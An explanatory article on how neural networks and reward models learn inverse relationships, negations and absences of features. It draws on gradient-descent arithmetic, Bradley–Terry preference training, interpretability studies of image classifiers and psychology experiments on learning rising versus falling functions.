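# How neural networks and reward models learn inverse and negated relationships

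## What counts as an inverse relationship, a negation and an absence

A neural network is a computer program that learns patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Descriptions of what a network has learned usually list features that make an answer more likely, such as pointed ears and whiskers for "cat". People also want networks to learn many relationships in which a feature or its absence counts against an answer. For example, a longer reply can be worse, and a missing symptom can rule out a disease. Whether networks learn these relationships less reliably than positive ones matters a good deal for reward models, which are networks trained on human or AI preferences to give a response a single score. Developers use those scores to train chatbots, so a scoring error can lead to recurring errors in a chatbot's responses.

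*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared plain answers with jargon-heavy rewrites. Reward models scored the rewrite higher in 47.5% of pairs, while a majority of human judges preferred it in only 20.9%. The models may have been unable to learn that less jargon is better, the training data may never have shown it, or the jargon may have appeared alongside something people did like, such as signs of expertise. Telling these explanations apart requires a few definitions and some idea of how training works.

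### Four meanings of "negative"

An **inverse relationship** is a pattern in data in which more of a feature goes with a lower output, label or reward, whereas in a positive association it goes with a higher one. If people mark an answer down for every unexplained technical term, jargon and approval are inversely related, even if nobody wrote the word "not". Whether a relationship is inverse or positive depends partly on which feature is counted, since "less jargon is better" and "more plain wording is better" can describe the same judgements. The claim that the inverse version is harder for a network to learn therefore only makes sense if we know which of the two features the network represents.

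A **negation** is a word or phrase, such as "not", that reverses or excludes what it applies to. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, report language models completing "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". They also point out that "not" is an unusual clue because it can attach to any concept and favours no particular answer until the network combines it with the concept it negates. In a sentence about the country where the Colosseum stands, by contrast, "Colosseum" and "country" each independently make "Italy" more likely.

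**Absence** is a fact about the input, such as a photograph containing no collar or an answer citing no source. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for whether a network uses such a fact or ignores it. A unit in the network encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the input makes the unit less active. The paper's example is a classifier that must tell an Irish setter from similar breeds. The setter's own snout and feet raise the "Irish setter" output, and another breed's snout lowers it. A unit that did not react to the other breed's snout would fail the test.

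A **negative training signal** is a penalty, and its sign sets the direction in which training changes the network. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs and receives a score for each. A positive score makes the output more likely in future and a negative score makes it less likely, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The sign of the signal does not determine the sign of the association it teaches. For example, a developer who penalises an answer for leaving out its sources uses a negative signal to teach a positive association between sources and reward. Rewarding a plain answer uses a positive signal to teach a negative association.

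A model that handles one of these well may still fail at the others. Suppose a reward model has correctly learned an inverse relationship, so that its score falls with each technical term. If a cardiologist asks for an explanation and adds "do not simplify", the model still ranks the plainest answer first, because the negation in the request has no effect on the score. Image classifiers provide a real example. Hesse and colleagues found that classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, use the absence of concepts to classify images, even though they take only pictures as input and so have no "not" to process.

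### Weights, gradient steps and pretraining

A network passes its input through layers of simple units, often called neurons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a weight as the strength of a connection between two units. Activity in one unit raises activity in the next if the weight between them is positive, and lowers it if the weight is negative. A network can therefore use negative weights to encode both inverse relationships and absences.

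Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is on an example. For each weight, the training program computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. This update is called a gradient step, and gradient descent repeats it over many examples. The weights usually stay fixed after deployment, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes, so a wrong sign learned in training stays wrong until someone retrains the model.

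Developers train large models in stages. During pretraining, which takes weeks or months, a language model learns to predict text in an enormous and varied collection. Developers then refine the resulting base model in post-training, using much less data, chosen more carefully. A reward model normally starts as a language model too, and its developers add a small layer that converts the network's final internal state into one number. It therefore already has a vast number of associations from ordinary text, and whatever handling of "not" it learned there, before it is trained on human judgements.

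### How a reward model learns from pairs

People find it hard to say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1, but they can often say which of two answers is better. The usual training data for a reward model therefore consist of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. To turn choices into scores, developers borrow a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B)

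The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z into a probability. The predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is 0.73 if A scores one point more than B, 0.5 if their scores are equal, and 0.27 if A scores one point less.

A reward model's predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores, so scores of 5 and 4 yield the same prediction as scores of −4 and −5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A negative score therefore does not indicate disapproval, and a reward model can give higher scores to responses with less jargon without giving any response a negative score.

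The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people actually made:

loss = −log sigmoid(score of chosen − score of rejected)

When the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31, and when it scores 1 lower, the loss is 1.31. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) says, roughly, that gradient descent on this loss pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. The push is stronger where the model has the order wrong.

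A reward model with a single weight w illustrates the procedure. Its score is w times the number of technical terms in a response, and w starts at 0. An annotator chooses a response with one technical term over a response with three. Both score 0, so the model gives the choice a probability of 0.5. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is 1, so a step of size 0.1 moves w to −0.1. The responses now score −0.1 and −0.3, and this gap of 0.2 raises the probability of the annotator's choice to 0.55. The model has begun to learn an inverse relationship, stored as a negative weight. The same step would have moved w to +0.1 if the annotator had chosen the other response, and would have left w at 0 if both responses had contained the same number of technical terms.

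Real responses differ in many ways at once, so we can't tell from an annotator's choice alone which difference mattered. Zhao gives the example of two answers to a medical question. The chosen one is more cautious, and the rejected one is shorter but omits a critical caveat. A reward model could fit that choice by scoring either caution or length higher. If it scored length higher, length would be a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but isn't the reason the label is right. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, lists susceptibility to such correlations among the problems that reward models share with automatic evaluation metrics. Researchers try to isolate a single feature with counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of a response that differ, as nearly as possible, only in that feature. The jargon rewrites were such pairs.

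### What a probe can establish

A reward model that gives higher scores to responses with jargon might fail to detect the jargon, or it might detect it but attach the wrong sign, raising the score instead of lowering it. The scores alone don't always show which is happening. To test what a network's internal activations encode, researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on them. A probe can show, for instance, whether the activations encode that a response contains jargon or that a sentence contains a negation.

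A successful probe for "not" is weak evidence that a model responds correctly to the word. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a probe's high accuracy shows that the information can be decoded but leaves open whether the network uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this by splitting a model's activations into simpler components and ranking them in two ways: by how closely they matched the probe's weights, and by how strongly changing them would move the model's choice between "True" and "False". Many of the components the probe relied on had little influence on the answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions on the network to confirm them.

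### What would show an asymmetry

A low score on negated questions proves little by itself, because the questions may be hard for other reasons. It has to be compared with the score on a matched control, which is a positive version of the same task with equal data and difficulty. Zhou and colleagues came fairly close to this with 648 pairs of prompts that differ only in a word such as "not" or "cannot". They gave both prompts in a pair the same two candidate answers and checked which one each model rated higher. Six open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, which are well behind today's best systems, were right on 91.8% to 96.5% of the positive prompts and 45.2% to 57.6% of the negated ones.

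Llama 3.1 was right on 95.2% of positive prompts and 50.5% of negated ones. If it had ignored "not", it would have ranked the two answers the same way in both versions and scored about 4.8% on the negated prompts. The negation clearly had some effect, but it was often too weak to change the answer. The control covers only the wording of the prompts, not the pretraining text, where sentences about birds flying probably outnumber sentences about animals that cannot fly.

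A reward model shouldn't be faulted for missing an inverse relationship that its training data don't show, so the data are the first thing to check. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs behind the jargon result, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response contained jargon, that response was chosen 54.4% of the time. The data seem to lean slightly towards jargon, but this count isn't conclusive, because people may dislike jargon and still choose responses that contain it when those responses are better in other respects. Settling the question would require training pairs that differ only in jargon.

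*Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (2026) tested reward models that score videos of robots at work. The models penalised bad behaviour too lightly, assigning rising rewards even while the robot was failing. The paper attributes this to a shortage of real failures in the training data.

An older vision experiment shows how to test whether the training data are responsible. For some pairs of objects, people find the first among copies of the second faster than they find the second among copies of the first. *Visual Search Asymmetry* (2021) reports a similar imbalance in a network trained on ordinary photographs, in a task that depended on the direction of lighting. Training the network on photographs rotated by 90 degrees reversed the imbalance and left its size roughly the same, so the imbalance came from the photographs.

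The equivalent test for a reward model would train two copies of the same network on one set of counterfactual pairs, one with the jargon-heavy response marked as chosen and one with the labels swapped. The number of pairs, the wording and the size of the difference would then be identical, so any remaining gap in accuracy or learning speed would need another explanation, and the starting point is an obvious candidate. If pretraining has left the network with a weight of +0.5 on jargon, the copy that must reach −0.5 has to change its weight by a full point, while the other is already at its target of +0.5. Before attributing slower learning to the inverse relationship, a researcher would have to repeat the test from a neutral starting point, or with features that pretraining had tilted the other way.

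## Whether gradient descent favours plus over minus

If two copies of a network start from a neutral point and one trains on the other's labels with every sign reversed, gradient descent gives neither an advantage. A short calculation shows this for a single weight, and much the same argument works for a network of any size.

### Why the sign drops out

Take a feature x with an average of zero and a variance of σ², and a target y = s·x, where s is +1 for a positive association and −1 for an inverse relationship. A model with one weight w predicts w·x, and its loss is half the squared difference between the prediction and the target. Averaged over the data, the gradient of that loss is −σ²(s − w). A gradient step of size η therefore gives

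new w = w + ησ²(s − w)

new error = (1 − ησ²) × old error

where the error is s − w, the distance the weight still has to travel. The factor (1 − ησ²) doesn't contain s. If ησ² is 0.1 and w starts at zero, the error shrinks by a tenth at every step, and the weight comes within 0.05 of its target after 29 steps, whether that target is +1 or −1.

The last layer of a large network is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each of the final internal activations by an output weight and adds up the results. If we reverse the sign of every target, so that 3 becomes −3, and of every output weight, the network makes the opposite prediction about the opposite target, so its loss on each example stays the same. In the gradient for an earlier weight, the minus signs from the error and the output weights cancel, so the earlier layers change exactly as in the original network, while the output weights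 change by the opposite amount. The two networks therefore remain mirror images after every training step. Developers normally draw the starting output weights at random from a distribution that is symmetric about zero, which makes any set of weights as likely as its mirror image. Averaged over random starts, the network therefore learns the reversed target exactly as fast as the original.

The Bradley–Terry loss has the same property. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in every pair reverses the score difference, and flipping the sign of the output weights reverses it back. The earlier layers don't need to be random for this to hold, so a reward model made of a pretrained language model and a new final layer should learn fully reversed preferences as easily as the original ones, however lopsided its pretraining was.

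Few people want to reverse every preference, though. Someone who wants less jargon still wants correct and helpful answers, so only one relationship among many changes sign. The symmetry then has to hold for individual inputs, and *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) explains why it does in fully connected networks, where every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. If the first layer's starting weights come from a symmetric distribution, flipping the sign of one input throughout the training data produces the same learned function with that input flipped. The result covers Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) states the result for plain gradient descent and for the stochastic version, which trains on small random batches.

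Equal speed also depends on the data. An input that is spread evenly around zero and independent of the other inputs is sufficient, but features such as jargon and signs of expertise may well occur together. With two features of variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, a linear model with a step size of 0.1 takes 16 steps to learn that both are good and 149 to learn that one is good and the other bad.

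### Where the symmetry breaks

Pretraining can leave a network biased towards one sign. If ησ² is still 0.1 but the weight starts at +0.5 instead of zero, getting within 0.05 of the target takes 22 steps for a target of +1 and 33 for a target of −1. The inverse relationship starts three times as far from its target but takes only 50% more steps, because each step removes a fixed share of the remaining error.

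The delay can be much longer in a network with more than one layer. Suppose a model predicts a·b·x, with one weight in each of two layers. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so if a and b start equal, they stay equal, and their product is a square, which can't be negative. If the product starts at +0.5 and the target is −1, the product falls to zero and stops at a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes even though the loss is still high. A small initial difference between a and b lets the model escape eventually. With a step size of 0.1 and a variance of 1, making that difference ten times smaller adds about 24 steps to the delay.

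*From Lazy to Rich* (2024) proves a general version of this for two-layer linear networks whose layers are balanced, which roughly means that their weights are equally large. In its simulations, rounding errors pushed the weights off the saddle point only after what the paper calls catastrophic slowing. The paper also retrained networks that had already learned a hierarchy of living things. Those with nearly balanced layers were slower to learn a partly reversed version of the task, but they were also slower when they only had to scale up what they had already learned. Large language models aren't linear, and their layers are unlikely to balance exactly, so reward models won't necessarily stall in the same way. But the result does suggest that the figures of 22 and 33 steps could understate how many steps a network needs to reverse something it has already learned.

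A reward model with a new final layer does not inherit this lean in its scores, although its inner layers may still make some combinations of features easier to learn than others. The lean matters more when developers continue training an existing reward model or ask a language model to judge answers by writing "Yes" or "No", because in both cases the output weights come from earlier training.

Coding features as 0 and 1 breaks the symmetry in a different way. Let x be 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the model predict w·x + b, where the bias b is a constant added to every prediction. Both w and b start at zero. The solution for y = x is w = 1 and b = 0, which differs from the starting point only in w, while the solution for y = 1 − x is w = −1 and b = 1, which differs in both. If half the examples contain the feature and the step size is 0.1, every prediction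 is within 0.05 of its target after 114 steps for y = x and after 139 for y = 1 − x. When absence is coded as −½ and presence as +½, both relationships take 91 steps.

The effect was much larger in an experiment on restricted Boltzmann machines, an older type of network that learns how probable different patterns of zeros and ones are. In *How to Center Binary Deep Boltzmann Machines*, Melchior, Fischer and Wiskott (2013) trained them on rows of nine pixels with a single pixel on, and then on a flipped version with a single pixel off. In one typical setting, the networks reached an average log-likelihood of −21.40 on the original rows and −28.28 on the flipped ones. Higher is better, and a perfect model would score −19.78. A model that captured only how often each pixel was on would score about −28.3, so the networks had learned almost nothing about how the pixels go together in the flipped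 rows.

Limited capacity can't explain that failure, because a simple change of weights turns a good model of the original rows into an equally good model of the flipped ones. When Melchior and colleagues subtracted the average from every variable, the scores rose to −20.79 and −20.85. Even without that correction, setting the initial biases to match the average pixel raised the score on the flipped rows from −28.28 to −21.09.

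The problem doesn't affect a reward model's final layer, because a constant added to every score cancels out in the Bradley–Terry loss. This cancellation doesn't apply to the inner layers, so how they encode absences could still matter.

Rare features are slow to learn in both directions. A feature that appears in half the examples has a variance of 0.25, while one that appears in a hundredth of them has a variance of 0.0099, so each step removes about 1/25 as much of its error. With centred features and a step size of 0.1, removing 95% of the error takes 119 steps for the common feature and 3,025 for the rare one, whether the relationship is positive or negative. Rarity creates an asymmetry only when one direction has fewer examples than the other, as with the robot videos that contained too few failures.

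If networks in general learn "less is better" less reliably than "more is better", the cause must be the starting weights, the coding or the data rather than the update rule, at least for networks that learn from targets or pairs. Penalising a model's own outputs raises separate problems, because the penalty also affects which outputs the model produces next.

### Why people learn rising lines faster

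People show an asymmetry of this kind. Psychologists study it with tasks like the one DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) gave to 108 students in *Extrapolation*. On each of 200 training trials, a bar on a screen showed the amount of an unknown substance, and the student adjusted a second bar to predict how much arousal it would cause. A third bar then showed the right answer. The only straight line in that experiment was a rising one, but other studies have compared rising and falling lines.

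In *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs*, Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues cite six studies from 1968 to 1981, four of them led by the psychologist Berndt Brehmer, as evidence that people learn increasing functions faster than decreasing ones. In the earliest, by Naylor and Clark, one group learned z = 40 + 0.8x and the other learned z = 90 − 0.8x, each with random error added. The groups were matched on the distributions of both the cues and the correct answers. Predictions correlated more closely with the correct answers in the group that learned the increasing function.

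Busemeyer and colleagues then tried to reproduce the gap in a small neural network. It has a row of input units for the possible cues, a row of output units for the possible answers, and a weight between every input and every output. After each trial, the learning rule changes a weight in proportion to the activity of its input unit and the error at its output unit. When the starting weights are random and centred on zero, the network learns rising and falling lines at the same rate, because switching between them only relabels the output units and the learning rule is the same for all of them. The network reproduced the human gap when its starting weights made it predict y = x.

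The researchers chose those weights because they knew about the human result. The simulation therefore shows that expecting a rising line would be enough to produce the gap, but not that people have this expectation. Similarly, in *Incorporating prior biases in network models of conceptual rule learning*, Choi, McDaniel and Busemeyer (1993) had to build human biases into the weights of one of their networks before its order of difficulty for logical rules matched people's.

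*The Human Kernel* (2015) provides separate evidence for the expectation itself. In almost all function-learning experiments, it reports, people tend to fall back on straight lines, especially the line with slope 1 and intercept 0. Busemeyer and colleagues report that people do best when the variables' names suggest the true relationship and worst when they suggest a different one. Price and quality, for example, suggest a rising line, while the dose of a sedative and a patient's activity suggest a falling one. People who start with misleading names still gradually learn the correct relationship.

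A more recent experiment suggests where this expectation could come from. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, asked a language model to invent about 10,000 realistic prediction tasks, such as predicting weight from calories eaten. About three quarters of the resulting relationships were linear, and most of those had positive slopes. The researchers trained a second network on these tasks until it could learn a new relationship from a sequence of examples. Its mean squared error was 0.526 on rising lines and 0.934 on falling ones. The difference in speed was smaller. The network reached its lowest error after 13.3 examples for rising lines and 14.2 for falling ones.

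Nobody built a preference for rising lines into that network, so it probably came from the tasks. Jagadish and colleagues could test this by training another copy on the same tasks with all the slopes reversed. If so, that copy should learn falling lines better than rising ones, as the vision network did when its training photographs were rotated.

### Rising and falling rules in a prompt

Language models can also learn a relationship from examples in their prompt, without any change to their weights. Any preference for rising relationships in this kind of learning must come from earlier training or the wording of the prompt.

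Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, noticed a "strong bias toward increasing positive functions" in OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which they call GPT-3. They gave it five tasks in a row, each with five points from a different falling line. The slopes averaged −2 and the intercepts were close to −100. Before each task, they asked the model for predictions at 20 evenly spaced inputs. These predictions at first followed a rising line, but after two tasks they followed a falling one. The bias was therefore easy to overcome in this setting, although the experiment didn't compare errors on rising and falling lines of equal difficulty.

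Newer models are good at learning functions in general. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen-3 models up to 49 examples from random curves. The models' errors were generally close to those of Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that was given the curves' smoothness in advance. The random curves were as likely to fall as to rise, and the main results average over both, so they don't show whether the models learn one direction better than the other. A modest amount of further training also changed the models' bias, in this case towards smoother curves.

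*Uncovering Implicit Bias in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Concept Learning* (Wang, 2025) contains the clearest comparison of opposite rules. Each prompt had 20 examples such as "Alice has 5 of the 10 boxes", each labelled "Yes" or "No" according to whether Alice had "the desired quantity". The hidden rule was "more than half" in some prompts and "less than half" in others. The model then had to judge a new case. Each rule had 500 prompts, and the correct answer was "Yes" for half of them, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

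| Model | "More than half", from examples | "Less than half", from examples | "More than half", rule stated | "Less than half", rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 77.2% | 41.8% | 84.2% | 77.0% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 90.6% | 44.2% | 92.2% | 90.2% |
| K2-65B | 92.8% | 78.4% | 94.2% | 92.8% |

Both OLMo models did worse than chance on "less than half". The larger one's answers fitted the opposite rule in 55.8% of cases, even after 20 examples of the correct rule. When the prompt stated the rule in plain English, the gap shrank to two points. The model could apply "less than half" but had trouble inferring it from examples.

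Wang suggests that "less than" contains a hidden negation and is therefore logically more complex. That seems doubtful for these two rules, because they sort the cases into the same two groups, except when Alice has exactly half. They differ in which group gets the answer "Yes". The models may have learned in pretraining to connect "Yes" and "the desired quantity" with having plenty of something. Replacing "Yes" and "No" with neutral labels, and the phrase with an invented word, would test this. If the gap disappeared, the wording would be its source. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly argues that small language models can't flip the meanings of labels based on examples in a prompt.

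Some reward models read examples of a user's past choices before they score a new pair of answers. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a test of whether they use those choices. The test swaps the chosen and rejected labels in the user's history, keeps every response unchanged, and counts how often the model's prediction reverses. It includes only cases where the model's original prediction was right and the swap clearly reverses what the user should prefer. A model that reversed its predictions less often for some features than for others would show the influence of its earlier training.

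### Reward models trained on swapped labels

Research on labelling errors comes closest to a mirrored-label experiment on reward models. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected responses in part of the training data. Accuracy barely changed until 30–40% of the pairs were swapped, but the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found a similar pattern in two small models, DeBERTa and Gemma-2-2B. With 10% of labels swapped, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. With 30% swapped, DeBERTa was still right on more than 61% of pairs, and it fell to chance only at 50%.

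The Bradley–Terry loss explains why a reward model can still rank responses accurately when many of its training labels are wrong. If everyone agreed on the better response and a share q of the labels were then swapped at random, the score difference that minimises the loss would be log((1 − q)/q). That is 2.2 when q is 10%, 0.85 when it is 30%, and zero when it is 50%. As q rises towards 50%, the gap narrows but the better response still scores higher. Above 50% the sign reverses, so a model trained with 90% of labels swapped should be as confident in the reversed preferences as a model trained with 10% swapped is in the original ones.

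*Aligning to Illusions* swapped at most 50% of the labels, so it didn't test that prediction. Its result at 50% is still some evidence against a strong initial lean towards the responses people prefer, because labels swapped at that rate favour neither direction and a model with that lean would probably have stayed above chance. Models trained on these labels did still rank responses by length. That doesn't reveal a built-in preference for long or short responses, since a random final layer could turn the same internal signal for length into either one.

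Training on 100% swapped labels would be an easy way to complete the experiment. But even if the model learned exactly the reverse preferences, that wouldn't show whether it can learn to dislike jargon while still valuing the expertise that often comes with it, because the swap would teach it to prefer wrong and unhelpful answers along with plain ones.

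## How networks use the absence of a feature

When a photograph contains no collar, a unit that detects collars stays at zero and contributes nothing to the next layer. For the missing collar to make a later unit more active, the extra activity has to come from somewhere else. Hesse and colleagues identify a possible source, which helps explain why networks detect some absences easily and overlook others.

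### Building "A and not B"

Their test for whether a unit encodes an absence is causal. For example, adding a snout to a photograph, and changing nothing else, has to make the unit less active. It isn't enough for the unit to tend to be active on photographs without snouts.

The simplest such unit has a negative weight from a detector for concept B and a source of positive activation for B to reduce. Suppose the unit has a weight of +1 from a detector for A and −1 from a detector for B, and outputs zero whenever its total input is negative, as many units in image networks do. It outputs 1 if the picture contains A but not B, and 0 otherwise, so it computes "A and not B". Replacing A with a constant bias of +1 would give "not B". Biologists use a similar scheme to model motion detection in fruit flies, in which rightward motion excites a neuron and leftward motion inhibits it. An approaching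 predator produces motion in several directions, so the fly can distinguish it from something moving right.

To test whether a network would learn this solution, Hesse and colleagues generated 20,000 small images, each with 8 to 12 pixels in mixtures of red and blue. Half of the images also had one green pixel, and the researchers trained a two-layer network to classify images by whether they contained green. After training, the "no green" output had a positive weight from a channel that responded to red and blue and a negative weight from a channel that responded to green. The output's average activity was 0.22 on images without green and fell to −0.11 when the researchers added a green pixel.

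The red and blue pixels carry no information about the right answer. The network relied on them because it had no biases, which left them as its only source of positive activation. On a black image both of its outputs would be zero, so it couldn't detect that green was missing. Training such a tiny network didn't always succeed, and the researchers reported the best of five runs. The experiment shows that gradient descent can find the construction but gives little evidence of how reliably it does so.

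### Ruling out the neighbours

Hesse and colleagues used ImageNet to test for the same effect in full-sized classifiers. For each channel in a network's last layer before classification, they found the 100 photographs that activated it most. They then pasted a 48-pixel-wide patch into a corner of each photograph and measured the channel's average activity again.

| Patch added | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
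|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Random patches had little effect, so damage to the picture can't explain the drop in the last row. The least activating patches cancelled most of the channel's response to photographs that it normally responds to strongly. Some suppression is unsurprising, because the researchers picked those patches for the channel's weak response to them, but a patch can also get a weak response by being irrelevant to the channel, as most random ones are. The suppression was statistically significant in all 512 channels of VGG19, in 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and in 615 of 768 units in a vision transformer, a more recent type of image network. Those counts include weak effects.

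The patches that suppress a channel often show close relatives of the class it supports. For example, one channel that matters for recognising border collies becomes less active when it receives parts of a Leonberger, another breed of dog. The researchers found this pattern by inspecting examples, and they chose the published patches by hand. Still, the pattern makes sense, because ruling out similar breeds helps a network identify a dog's breed, which is harder than telling a dog from a car.

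Garcia-Gasulla, Parés and colleagues (2017), in *On the Behavior of Convolutional Nets for Feature Extraction*, had found something similar using statistics. They compared each feature's activity on one class of images with its activity on all the others, across 11 datasets. In the convolutional layers of VGG16, unusually low activity distinguished classes about as often and as strongly as unusually high activity. For example, a feature that responded to colourful birds on branches was unusually inactive for four dull-coloured species that live near water. This balance is partly arithmetic, since a feature can't be above its average on some classes without being below it on others. Like a successful probe, the result shows only that the information is available, not that the network uses it.

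Hesse and colleagues tested whether a network uses such information by pasting eight suppressing patches around the border of each photograph that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. The network's classification changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. Most of that difference probably comes from the presence of other features, because a patch showing another breed is also direct evidence for that breed. When the patches could only lower units' activity, the classification changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Absence therefore affects the network's decisions, though only modestly in this test. The test may understate the total effect because its patches were chosen for a single channel.

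### When "no patch" comes to mean "malignant"

A network can also learn to use the absence of a feature when its developers don't want it to. In a well-known collection of skin-lesion photographs, coloured patches often appear next to benign lesions, and a classifier can use the patch as a shortcut. Hesse and colleagues made this shortcut completely reliable in training by adding a patch to every benign image and to no malignant one. They then tried two corrections.

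Both corrections use attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much each pixel contributed to a given output. The standard correction adds a penalty to the loss when pixels inside the patch contribute to the output for the correct class. Only benign training images have patches, so this penalty applies only to the "benign" output. The researchers' version splits the penalty between the "benign" and "malignant" outputs. The table gives accuracy on new images, averaged over five training runs.

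| Correction | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Presence only | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Presence and absence | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

Without a correction, the network classified 96% of benign lesions that had no patch as malignant. It had learned to treat the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy, as well as to associate patches with benign lesions.

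The standard correction looks fairly successful except on malignant lesions with a patch, where the network was right only 17% of the time, compared with 88% for malignant lesions without one. To see how this can happen, suppose a patch adds 3 to the "benign" output and subtracts 3 from the "malignant" output. The classification depends on the gap between the outputs, which the patch shifts by 6. Removing only the patch's effect on the "benign" output still leaves a shift of 3, which may be enough to make the network classify a cancer as benign.

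Penalising both outputs raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.43 on malignant lesions with a patch, a gain several times larger than the variation between training runs. On the inverted set, where only malignant lesions have patches, average accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.59. Without any correction, it was 0.02.

The paper concludes that its strategy removes the bias, because average accuracy on images without patches reached 0.81, the same as for a network trained without any patches. That conclusion seems too strong, because a test set with no patches can't measure a patch's effect, and adding a patch to malignant lesions still cut accuracy from 0.88 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The extra benefit of treating absence also varied. In a version with a weaker shortcut, average accuracy on the inverted set was 0.41 without correction, 0.46 with the standard correction and 0.64 when absence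 was treated as well. For a vision transformer the figures were 0.16, 0.56 and 0.60, so most of the improvement came from the standard correction.

Preference data also contain shortcuts, but how these can survive correction depends on the model's number of outputs. A reward model has a single score, so a penalty on jargon's contribution to that score would apply whether jargon raises or lowers it. Like the skin-lesion classifier, an AI judge that answers "Yes" or "No" has a separate output for each answer, so correcting only one could leave half of the shortcut in place.

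### Why explanations tend to leave absences out

Attribution normally explains a network's output for the class it predicted by highlighting parts of the input picture, so it can't highlight a feature that is absent. If a missing snout helped the network choose "Irish setter", there are no snout pixels to highlight. Some methods also report only the size of each contribution, not its sign, which makes a feature that lowers an output look like one that raises it.

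Another common method, feature visualization, searches for inputs that activate a unit as strongly as possible. For a unit that computes "A and not B", those inputs contain plenty of A and as little B as possible, so B never appears in the explanation. In the green-pixel network, both methods attributed the "no green" output to the red and blue pixels, which supplied the positive activation, and missed the one pixel that determined the answer.

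Hesse and colleagues fix this by changing which inputs they examine. They compute the attribution for "Irish setter" on photographs of other animals to find out what counts against that class, and they look for inputs that make a unit as inactive as possible. The first step roughly doubled the computation needed for the skin-lesion experiment, which had only two classes, and the amount grows with the number of classes.

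Similar explanations of a reward model could easily underreport inverse relationships. If the model penalised jargon heavily, its highest-scoring responses would contain little of it. Someone who studied only those responses might find that they cite sources and answer the question, and wrongly conclude that the model ignores jargon. Adding jargon to the responses and scoring them again would reveal the penalty.

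### What pigeons and students find hard

Animals and people often learn more easily from a cue that is present than from one that is missing. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect, and Jenkins and Sainsbury first described it in pigeons in the 1960s. The birds see two displays that differ in a single mark. Some get food for pecking at the display with the mark, and others for pecking at the display without it. *The Role of Distinguishing Features in Discrimination Learning* (Sainsbury, 1969) reports that the first group learns to tell the displays apart and the second does not.

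Sainsbury's experiments supported an explanation based on where the birds peck. Birds in the first group peck at the mark. Those in the second group avoid it and peck at the parts that both displays share, which still earns them food some of the time. But pecking location can't fully explain the effect, because Reberg and Leclerc (1977), in *A feature positive effect in conditioned suppression*, also found it in rats learning which signals preceded a shock. The effect also reversed with a larger mark in *Effects of feature size and pretraining on the feature-positive effect in pigeons*, where birds learned faster from the mark's presence when it filled 0.5% of the display, but faster from its absence when it filled 7%.

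The human evidence is similar but less consistent. Rassin (2023), in *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect*, describes an experiment by Newman and colleagues in which people had to work out what made a card of symbols "good". They needed an average of 17.8 cards when good cards had a certain symbol, and 62.9 when good cards lacked it. Rassin's own test of 82 students found a much smaller gap. The students solved an average of 2.93 out of five puzzles about present symbols and 2.52 out of five about absent ones, and a fifth of them did better on the puzzles about absent symbols.

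Newman's two rules, like Wang's "more than half" and "less than half", sort the cases into the same two groups, so the sorting itself can't explain the extra difficulty. The difficulty may arise because people look for something the good cards share, which works badly when that is a missing triangle.

The closest thing to a direct test in a network is a model of pigeon learning. *Mechanisms of object recognition* (Soto and Wasserman, 2014) discusses pigeons that learned quickly when photographs with people earned food, and slowly when only photographs without people did. Soto and Wasserman reproduced this difference with a model that adjusts the connections between visual features and responses in proportion to its prediction error. *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* explains that such models are simple neural networks. Their learning rule is close to the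 gradient step for a single weight.

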